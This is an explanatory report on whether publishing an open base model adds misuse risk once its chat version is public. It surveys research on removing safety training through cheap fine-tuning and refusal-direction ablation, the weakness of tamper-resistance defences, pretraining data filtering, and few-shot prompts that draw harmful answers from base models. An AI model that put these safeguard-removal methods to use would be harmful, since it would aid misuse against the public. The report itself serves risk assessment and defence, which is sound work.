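# The marginal risk of releasing a base model when its chat version is already open

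## Base models, chat models and what counts as added risk

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model.

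A developer can publish the weights of at least two models, the base model and the chat model. The base model is the result of the first and longest phase of training. The developer then trains it further to make the chat model, usually including some training in refusing harmful requests. Most of the debate about open weights is about whether to publish a model at all. Once the chat model is public, the narrower question is how much more harm becomes likely if the developer also publishes the base model.

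### From base checkpoint to chat model

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting text from an enormous collection. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, pretrained the model it describes in *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, code, mathematics and reference material. The weights at the end of pretraining are the base checkpoint. All later training is called post-training. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests with good responses; reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well; and safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

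When asked how often to water a basil plant, a chat model answers, while a base model continues the text as if the question were the opening of a document. The continuation may be an answer, but it may just as well be the rest of a forum post about a plant that died, or more questions from a gardening page. A user who wants an answer can put a few other questions and their answers first, so that an answer is the natural continuation. This is called few-shot prompting, and developers routinely use it to test their base models.

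Such tests give a rough idea of what each phase contributes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put 25 worked examples before each question in a test of factual recall, and the larger of its two V4 base models scored 55.2%. The chat version of that model scored 45.0% when it answered immediately and 57.9% after long reasoning. The conditions differ, so the comparison is loose, but the model evidently had most of the facts before post-training. Post-training appears to add more to reasoning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the same chat model scored 31.7% without its trained reasoning mode and 95.2% with it.

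Post-training can add dangerous skills too. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and on the *GLM-5.3* model card it credits every gain to post-training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai writes that this ability developed faster than it had expected. A base model therefore lacks the skills added in post-training as well as the refusals, and an attacker would want some of those skills.

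Pre-training and post-training have become hard to separate. Alibaba's model team, Qwen, describes its small Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base as "pre-trained only" and intends it for fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) and research, "not direct interaction". Yet Qwen had already trained the model on the markers that separate speakers in a chat, to make later fine-tuning more efficient, and the model's page also lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The page for a larger sibling carries the same two labels, and a user there asked Qwen whether the checkpoint had received any assistant-style training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models whose developers added records of AI agents at work while they were still extending the length of text the models could handle, before post-training proper. A checkpoint with "base" in its name may therefore already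 have some of an assistant's habits, and it would need to be tested to find out whether it ever refuses a request.

### Who publishes base models

A developer cannot take back any weights it publishes. It can ask a hosting site to remove the files, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing copies still work and their owners can pass them on. *Background*, a chapter of the 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. NTIA also notes that very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well take-down requests work. Now that there are base models with more than a trillion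 parameters (weights), their developers have somewhat more leverage than they would over a model that fits on a laptop. Take-down requests are still a poor substitute for holding a base model back, which leaves the developer free to release it later.

Release practices for base models vary, even within one company. Moonshot AI published both the base and post-trained checkpoints of Kimi K2 in July 2025 because, according to *Kimi K2*, it wanted others to explore, refine and deploy models that plan and use tools. It later added two versions to its *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but no new base model. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, the company released the weights of the much larger Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists one post-trained model and no base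 model, and does not explain the change.

DeepSeek, by contrast, released its V4 preview in two sizes, each as both a base model and a post-trained one. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) dates the preview to 23 April 2026. DeepSeek gives no reason on the model card for releasing both versions.

OpenAI released two reasoning models in August 2025, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), but did not release their base models. The Interconnects newsletter post *gpt-oss* called the omission expected but a substantial loss for researchers. One researcher later published an attempt to rebuild the smaller base model, which VentureBeat covered in *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*.

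Qwen published base versions of at least some of its smaller Qwen3.5 models in early 2026. In August it released two Qwen3.8 models, but its dated release list includes no base version of either. Qwen describes the larger one, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, as the post-trained model. Z.ai's download table in *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* has no base checkpoint, and its GLM-5.3 card doesn't mention one, though the company did schedule the release of the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks after launch to allow more safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026).

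The fullest case for publishing a base model comes from the Institute of Foundation Models, whose K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot's K2. *K2-V2* (2025) argues that models have become more capable while the openness needed to study and adapt them has shrunk, and that a strong open base model would help with both. Its successor, *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), extends the policy of open release to every stage of training for six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

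The three big Chinese releases of summer 2026 (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3) all arrived without a listed base model. None of the three developers gives caution about misuse as the reason in these documents. A commercial explanation is at least as plausible, since competitors would want a base model for their own post-training. Low demand may also matter. In November 2025, the Hugging Face collection showed about 4,700 downloads for the Kimi K2 base model and 96,300 for the original chat version.

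### Marginal risk

In deciding whether to publish a base model, it is more useful to estimate the marginal risk than to ask whether the model is dangerous. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it, given everything already public. Kapoor and colleagues define it for open models in general as the extent to which these models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search.

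Whether a release appears to add risk can depend on what it is compared with. In a blog post on the paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which MIT researchers examined what a malicious user could learn from an open model about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that the world should avoid the spread of model weights, but they had not checked how much the same user could learn from the internet. RAND and OpenAI then ran studies with that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone. Those studies tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's models, but the same comparison is still needed to measure added risk.

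Kapoor and colleagues break an assessment into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists already, without the open model.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences, or strengthen old ones, against whatever the model adds.
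6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

When they applied these steps to seven earlier misuse studies, they judged six incomplete. In their own trial of the framework, they rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for faked sexual images of real people. The low rating dates from early 2024, long before an open model could achieve GLM-5.3's scores on exploitation. They also acknowledge that the framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

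NTIA's definition is close to theirs. It covers the additional risks and benefits that widely available weights bring, compared with closed models or other technologies. But NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies (including smaller AI models), and greater than the risk from weights already in wide circulation.

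When the chat model is already open, the assessment depends almost entirely on that last condition. Kapoor and colleagues describe five properties that set open models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run on the user's own machine, no way to withdraw access, and little or no monitoring. The published chat model has all five. Arguments about open weights usually rest on one or more of these properties, so most of them apply equally whether or not the base model is released. The added risk therefore depends mainly on how the base weights differ from the chat weights, which share the same pretraining. The baseline also includes other developers' open models, altered versions of the chat model shared online, and any older base model of similar strength.

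NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. A small marginal risk means that withholding the base model would prevent little harm, but the situation may still be unsafe. NTIA also observes that most research examines models after their release, which is too late to inform the decision. But a developer with an unpublished base model has both the base and chat checkpoints and can compare them before deciding.

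### A formula for the added risk

For a base release, the definition of marginal risk can take this form:

**added risk = Σ N × (q with base − q without) × h + B**

The sum (Σ) runs over groups of users, because a professional programmer has very different options from someone who has never opened a command line. For each group, N is the number of would-be misusers, q is the chance that one of them obtains a model that is both willing (it attempts the harmful request) and useful (its answer would help), and h is the harm each successful misuser then causes. B covers harms that only the base model makes possible, which comparing q values would miss.

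Both parts of q matter, because a base model that never refuses but rambles adds nothing for a user who cannot get a usable answer out of it. In principle, releasing the base model cannot lower q, since users can still choose the chat model.

The existing level of q also limits the difference. No probability exceeds 1, so a group can contribute at most N × (1 − q without) × h. If nine in ten members of a skilled group can already get what they need from the chat weights, even a perfect base model could raise the harm from that group by no more than a ninth. If only one in ten members of an unskilled group can, the harm could rise to at most ten times its current level. A real base model may not come near that limit, but only the unskilled group has room for a large effect.

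The formula simplifies by leaving out benefits, holding N fixed although publicity about a release might attract new misusers, and using the same h whichever model a person ends up with. Better defences would lower h. The numbers are also hard to obtain. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult" even for someone who could forecast model performance perfectly. The formula is probably most useful for locating a disagreement. Two people who disagree about a base release may differ about q for beginners or about B, and these questions require different evidence.

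### The argument that a base release changes little

The case for treating the base release as a minor step runs as follows:

1. The chat model's weights are public, and nobody can recall them.
2. Anyone who holds them can remove the safety training cheaply, or download a copy from somebody who has done so.
3. The resulting stripped chat model is at least as willing and useful, for a misuser's purposes, as the base model would be.
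4. So in every group of users, q with the base is about the same as q without it.
5. The base model makes no serious new kind of harm possible, so B is close to zero.
6. Therefore publishing the base model adds little risk.

The second premise has support from NTIA, which observes that adversaries can fine-tune away an open model's safeguards and then freely distribute the result. Distribution matters as much as fine-tuning because one skilled person can do the work for thousands of others. The third premise draws on the skills that post-training adds to the base model, most of which a chat model may keep after it is stripped of its safeguards. The fourth premise requires the second and third to hold for every group, including people who would not know where to look for a stripped model.

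The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the fourth premise. "About the same" describes the probabilities, but the added risk is their difference multiplied by N and h. One extra success per thousand attempts hardly matters for spam but could matter a great deal for a biological weapon.

Critics of the argument make three replies. First, a base model needs no jailbreak (a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer what it would normally refuse) and no change to its weights, because it never had safety training. Second, misusing it takes less skill, so q could rise among people who could not have removed a chat model's safety training or found a copy without it. Third, developers test base models less than chat models before release, so q and B may be unknown when the weights are published.

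## Pricing the removal of safety training from the chat model

The argument that releasing the base model changes little depends on its second premise, that anyone who holds the chat weights can remove the safety training cheaply. The costs researchers have published since 2023 range from a few cents to a few hundred dollars, and they have stayed low as models have grown. But most of these figures cover only part of what an attacker would spend. They are also for removing refusals, and other kinds of safeguard could cost far more to undo.

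### Why a little training undoes refusals

A model learns most of what it knows before post-training begins, so safety training mainly changes which requests it refuses. If a chat model refuses to explain how burglars defeat a particular lock, its pretraining data probably included text about that lock, and the information is still in the weights. An attacker only has to change how the model responds to such requests, which takes much less training than teaching it about locks.

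*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues that likens fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around capabilities that remain underneath. Further training on a related task quickly revives those capabilities. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar view by comparing amounts of data. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training, and 100 or fewer harmful examples undid most of it.

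A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which researchers can treat as positions in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that in each of 13 chat models, refusal largely depended on one direction in that space. Suppressing this direction made the models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

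*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds distinct directions for them, though refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Suppressing one direction left other components of refusal in place, so a very cheap edit may miss some refusals. The lowest prices may therefore be for incomplete removal, but fine-tuning can still remove safety training because it does not rely on refusal having a single internal source.

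### The first prices

Two more studies from 2023 put figures on fine-tuning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, attacked eight chat models from five organisations. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, took on what had been the most capable open model at its release. The table sets their results beside those of Qi and Arditi. (GPUs are the chips that run most large AI models.)

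| Study | Chat model | Harmful examples used | Money or hardware | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Answers with the worst harm rating: 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion parameters | 100 | Not priced | Answers with the worst harm rating: 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 100 | One GPU-hour | Models answered harmful questions and stayed helpful on ordinary ones |
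| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | Undisclosed | Under $200, one GPU | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% |
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 models, up to 72 billion parameters | No harmful answers needed | Under $5 for a 70-billion model | Harmful requests answered by Qwen 72B: 8.5% to 78% |

The last column mixes different measures. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5, and their percentages are the share rated 5. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals across 783 harmful prompts, which does not measure how good the answers were. The 20-cent figure shows how little data the attack needed, but it isn't a price for open weights, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service. With only ten examples, the small Llama 2 model reached 50% on Qi and colleagues' measure.

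Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident. After fine-tuning on a popular set of harmless instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer 31.8% of the time, up from 5.5%, and the small Llama 2 model did so 16.1% of the time, up from 0.3%. Some of the altered chat models in circulation have probably lost part of their safety training this way.

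Changing a model's weights can remove refusals that remain after a jailbreak prompt. When Lermen and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on the unaltered Llama 2 chat models, the models still refused between 35% and 55% of the time. With the same jailbreak, their fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model refused nothing. They kept the altered weights, the dataset and the exact methods private.

Arditi and colleagues cut the price for a model of that size from under $200 to under $5 within about a year. With their method, though, the largest Llama 2 chat model answered between 4% and 63% of harmful requests, depending on the test conditions, so an attacker who paid $5 might have ended up with a model that still refused much of the time.

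### Prices for current models

Researchers have since removed safety training from much larger models. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that fine-tuning removed the safety guardrails from DeepSeek-R1, a leading open reasoning model at the time, while preserving the quality of its responses. It reports the same weakness in closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allowed customers to fine-tune.

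The latest dollar figures for models of moderate size are no higher than the early ones. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), researchers spent about $9 weakening the refusals of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about $25 weakening those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, although this may not have removed the refusals completely.

Removing safety training costs more for a model with around a trillion parameters, but the cost is still modest. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an independent evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, submitted in April 2026, in which the fine-tuning attack used less than $500 of compute. This figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with the others.

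Some chat models refuse fewer requests to begin with. According to the same account, Kimi K2.5 refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological and other weapons than GPT 5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 did. Forkast reports an evaluation in which the newer Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations "without pushback". When a chat model already answers a request, an attacker doesn't need to spend anything on removing its safety training, and the base model's lack of refusals offers no advantage.

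The broadest test so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways. It scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than a tenth. At least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74 for every model, including five versions of a Llama 3 model that other researchers had specially hardened.

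An attacker probably gets more for the money now than before. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, cites evidence that the "safety gap" widens as models get larger. This gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Developers can measure it with the software that FAR.AI describes in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, which tests accuracy, refusals and text quality separately. Separate tests are useful because a model that stops refusing may also stop making sense.

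### What the headline prices leave out

The published figures mostly cover GPU rental and sometimes include the training data. They omit the time of the skilled people who did the work, and there are three other costs.

The first drawback of removing safety training is that the model may become less capable, though the early studies found little damage. Lermen and colleagues' altered model scored 63% on a general knowledge exam, and the original scored 62%. Arditi and colleagues found that most standard scores barely changed, though accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. But these tests consist of short questions. A model could keep its scores on them while getting worse at long programming tasks, which an attacker might want a current model to do.

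How much capability the model loses also depends on how aggressive the attack is. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost capability, some models scored as more harmful on the safety test but had lost so much ability that their answers might have had little practical use. The losses tended to be general. When a model's main capability score fell by a tenth or more, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

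Failed attempts also add to the cost. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with an attack and reported the most effective one that met their limit. An attacker might succeed much sooner, but someone who needed 40 attempts at $9 each would spend $360. If the $500 for Kimi K2.5 covered only one attempt, 40 attempts would cost $20,000, which an organised group could easily afford but a lone beginner probably could not.

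For the largest models, the hardware is likely to cost more than removing the safety training. Lermen and colleagues needed only one GPU to remove it from a 70-billion-parameter model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Twenty 80-gigabyte GPUs would barely hold the weights, without counting the memory needed to run the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among actors who can pay for the computing power and have the expertise to fine-tune and run them.

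A base model of the same size needs the same hardware, so releasing it doesn't help people who can't run the chat model. It does save an attacker from having to remove the safety training, including any failed attempts and the damage they cause, but the attacker then has to work without the benefits of post-training. Yang and colleagues gave this as a reason for attacking chat models, since the base models of 2023 followed instructions poorly and were therefore harder to misuse.

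An attacker could fine-tune the base model to follow instructions, but would again face the costs of data, computing and failed runs. It is also unclear whether a base model is easier to fine-tune for harmful use than a chat model. Hossain and colleagues saw possible differences in how well base and post-trained versions resisted attack, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. For someone who already has the skills and hardware, a base release therefore saves perhaps a few hundred dollars and some trial and error. Many people have neither, but one successful attacker can share with them a copy of the chat model with its safety training removed.

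### Safeguards that a base release bypasses

All of this assumes that safety training stays easy to remove. Developers and academics have spent several years trying to make it harder, mostly by changing post-training. One approach simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. Another, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing.

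Even if such a method worked, publishing the base model would let attackers bypass it. The base checkpoint was saved before post-training, so it contains the same pretrained knowledge without the protection.

Defences against hostile fine-tuning have not held up well so far. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but in outside tests the best methods last only several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

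All five hardened models in *TamperBench* also failed against at least one attack. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text alone. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They infer that unlearning hides the knowledge without removing it.

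Even a much better result might not deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a method multiplied an attacker's computing bill by ten, a hobbyist could still afford the attack, at least on small models.

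Developers can also supply separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, but anyone running the weights can switch them off. For now, a base release bypasses very little protection because the post-training safeguards are so weak.

### Safeguards that base and chat models share

A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the base model doesn't learn it. The chat model is trained from the base model and lacks the same knowledge, so releasing both doesn't help an attacker recover it.

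The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the full data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing terms from a list. In one version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the pretraining collection. In another, they used a small classifier during the last phase of training to recheck the flagged documents and restore some of the harmless ones. The two-stage process used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

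They then tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for knowledge relevant to weapons. In the harder format, where the models could not compare possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their general abilities showed no decline.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on the relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change the gap. The result is especially relevant here because none of these models had been through formal instruction tuning, so the protection was present in what were essentially base models.

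The attack needed little computing power, with each run taking about 17 hours on two GPUs. A real attacker would probably have more trouble finding the data. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection of about 24,000 documents, which, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create. They suggest that gathering good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If so, filtering raises the price of removal from hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands, though they acknowledge that nobody yet understands well how much data an attacker would need.

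Filtering is less effective when the attacker can supply the facts. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A person who can find the right paper may not gain much from a model that repeats its contents, but a model could still help by combining several papers. Adding circuit breaking made the models resist these questions too, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

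Filtering pretraining data also reduces a model's ability to help with harmful tasks much more than its willingness to try. Removing toxic or generally harmful text has not reliably produced models that keep refusing under attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be rude or attempt a harmful task without precise knowledge, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents. A filtered base model may well try to answer a request about a pathogen but get the answer wrong.

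It is uncertain how far the result extends to large models. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. The larger gpt-oss model has more than fifteen times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may need stricter filters because they learn more from each document. The way OpenAI built its filter could also explain the difference. Casper and colleagues suggest that results depend on such details, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. Casper and colleagues also see better evidence for filtering whole fields of science than for filtering narrow topics.

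For a developer with a large model to release, gpt-oss is the closer comparison. *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering pretraining data can produce a durable safeguard, but a developer would need to attack its own filtered base model before relying on that safeguard. Hacking knowledge may be especially hard to filter because attacking software and defending it require much of the same knowledge. Pretraining filters also don't stop post-training from adding skills, such as much of GLM-5.3's ability to exploit software flaws, but a base model would lack those skills anyway.

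Two other ideas would build protection into the base model. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistant training during pretraining. Tse and colleagues describe early work that confines selected capabilities to separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the release. Researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

### How durability changes the added risk

The effect of releasing a base model depends on when the developer added the chat model's safeguards and how long they last. Tse and colleagues treat durability as central to judging the risk that remains after any open release. It also determines how much protection the developer gives up by releasing the base model.

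As a hypothetical example, suppose that 90% of a skilled group can get a useful model that complies with harmful requests by removing the chat version's safety training, and that 60% could get one from the base model. If everyone in that 60% can also succeed with the chat version, publishing the base model leaves the share who succeed at 90%. Suppose the developer then finds a post-training safeguard that only 30% of the group can defeat. Without the base model, the share who succeed falls from 90% to 30%. If the developer also publishes the base model, at least 60% succeed, so at least half of that reduction is lost.

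*Deep Ignorance* offers a more concrete case. A developer might filter its pretraining data and then add circuit breaking to the chat model. Someone with the right scientific papers would have to fine-tune the chat model before it would use them. The base model would be protected only by the data filtering, so the same person could put the papers in the prompt. Releasing the base model would not supply the knowledge that both models lack, but it would remove the need for fine-tuning.

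A durable safeguard would also achieve less if a rival had already published an equally capable model without one, because attackers could use that model instead. Withholding the base model would protect little for the same reason. The safeguard and the decision about the base model both matter most when the chat model is ahead of other open models in some dangerous skill.

Refusals are currently so fragile that people with the skill and hardware to use the chat weights can remove them easily. Releasing the base model would add more risk if post-training safeguards became harder to remove.

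## Testing what the base model does with a prompt alone

A base model has no safety training to get past, so strictly speaking it needs no jailbreak. This is the first reply to the argument that a base release changes little. But a misuser needs a usable answer, and whether a base model gives one depends heavily on the prompt. In published tests, the same base model could attempt most harmful requests or refuse nearly all of them, depending on the text before the question.

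### Why a bare question often fails

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that a base model given a bare question commonly repeats it, adds further questions, supplies background without answering, or answers poorly.

Worked examples in the prompt make a proper answer more likely. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested which parts of the examples matter, using MT-Bench, an established set of ordinary, harmless tasks scored out of 10. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 6.95 with three questions and their answers. Three answers without the questions worked almost as well, at 6.83. Three questions without answers lowered the score to 4.48, presumably because the model tends to continue a list of questions with another question. Pairing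 each question with the answer to a different one also lowered the score, so the content of the examples matters as well as their format.

The examples don't need to teach the model much. Lin and colleagues fed the answers of a small Llama 2 chat model to its base model one token at a time, and checked what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's 78% of the time, and the chat model's token was among its top three choices 92% of the time. The models differed mostly on stylistic words, such as greetings and linking words, and on words of apology or refusal. They differed most near the start of an answer. This comparison overstates how well the base model would do alone, because at every step it had the chat model's answer so far to guide it. Without that guidance, it might go wrong in the first few words and never recover.

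Lin and colleagues then wrote a general assistant prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful and responsible assistant and gives three example exchanges in about 670 words. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses to 1,000 test instructions. The Llama 2 70B base model averaged 4.74 out of 5 with this prompt, compared with 4.67 for the chat version. With only the question in a simple template, the base model averaged 3.33.

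Later base models have not matched their chat versions this closely. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, Llama 2 70B with URIAL again came close to its chat version, at 7.11 against 7.20. Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 against 8.74, and the base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 against 8.99 for the chat version. Much of the gap came from follow-up questions, on which the Llama 3 base model scored only 5.09. On first answers, the base model's score rose only from 7.61 to 7.71 between Llama 2 and Llama 3, while the chat model's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Most of the visible improvement in answering questions therefore seems to have come from post-training, and the prompt did not reproduce it in the base model.

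Better prompts can close part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues searched for additional examples that worked well, and raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B's first answers to 7.81, not far below the chat version's 8.27. Adding randomly chosen examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. They also found that a base model is unusually sensitive to how the software picks each token. With suitable settings, one Mistral base model answered reasonably well without any examples.

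### A test with harmful questions

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, tried few-shot prompting on harmful requests. They tested five base models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Baichuan2 and InternLM families, along with their chat versions. They used 240 questions, 30 in each of eight categories: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy and economic harm.

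The researchers asked each base model the questions in four ways: with nothing added, after the URIAL prompt, after a few plain examples, and after examples prepared by hand to draw out fuller answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the chat models on harmful data, using Yang and colleagues' method, and asked them the questions with nothing added.

GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth (how much evidence the answer gave) and technical detail. Relevance measured how far the answer did what the user had asked, and refusals and off-topic answers scored 1 on it. The average of the five scores served as a measure of risk.

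For Llama 2 7B, the base model averaged 3.05 with a bare question and 4.30 with the prepared examples, while the fine-tuned chat model averaged 3.93. For the 70B version, the figures were 3.13, 4.20 and 3.70. The prepared examples gave the highest average for all five base models. They also worked in every category and, less effectively, in Chinese, German and French. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that almost anyone could misuse a base model this way, without special knowledge or training.

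The table shows the results for the smallest and largest Llama 2 models. Its last column is a recalculation that averages only relevance and detail.

| Llama 2 model and prompt | Relevance | Detail | Average of all five scores | Average of relevance and detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base, bare question | 3.93 | 2.18 | 3.05 | 3.06 |
| 7B base, URIAL | 2.52 | 1.98 | 3.61 | 2.25 |
| 7B base, plain examples | 4.57 | 2.55 | 3.75 | 3.56 |
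| 7B base, prepared examples | 4.44 | 3.52 | 4.30 | 3.98 |
| 7B fine-tuned chat, bare question | 3.92 | 2.85 | 3.93 | 3.39 |
| 70B base, bare question | 3.55 | 2.02 | 3.13 | 2.79 |
| 70B base, URIAL | 1.22 | 1.49 | 3.29 | 1.36 |
| 70B base, plain examples | 4.72 | 2.55 | 3.71 | 3.64 |
| 70B base, prepared examples | 4.22 | 3.30 | 4.20 | 3.76 |
| 70B fine-tuned chat, bare question | 3.14 | 2.28 | 3.70 | 2.71 |

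### What the average hides

Clear refusals raise the five-score average. With the URIAL prompt, the 70B base model scored 1.22 for relevance, so it must have refused or missed the point of nearly every request. But it scored 4.99 for both clarity and accuracy, and 3.77 for depth, because a polite, well-argued refusal is clear, accurate and full of reasons. Its average was 3.29, compared with 3.13 for the bare question, so by this measure the model was riskier when it refused almost every request than when it usually tried to answer.

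The URIAL prompt explains the refusals. It includes a statement that the assistant may decline controversial requests, and in one of its three examples the assistant responds to a question about violent revenge with sympathy and safer suggestions. In their own tests on harmful requests, Lin and colleagues found that the prompt raised the 70B base model's safety score from 1.50 to 4.96 out of 5 without any change to the weights.

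Relevance and detail are the best measures here of willingness and usefulness. URIAL ranks last when only those two scores are counted, as it should. The prepared examples' lead over the fine-tuned chat model grows from 0.37 to 0.60 for the 7B model, and from 0.50 to 1.05 for the 70B model, so the faulty average does not explain the main result.

The separate scores also show that it was easier to get compliance than useful answers. Plain examples produced the highest relevance in the table but left detail at about 2.5. The prepared examples raised detail to 3.52 and 3.30 and lowered relevance slightly. Someone had to write those examples carefully, but others could then copy them.

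A second weakness, which is harder to correct, is that the base models received detailed examples while the fine-tuned chat models received a bare question. When both received the bare question, the fine-tuned chat version did better on relevance and detail for all three 7B models, but the base did slightly better for Llama 2 13B and 70B. The fine-tuned chat models might also have improved with examples, but the researchers did not report trying this.

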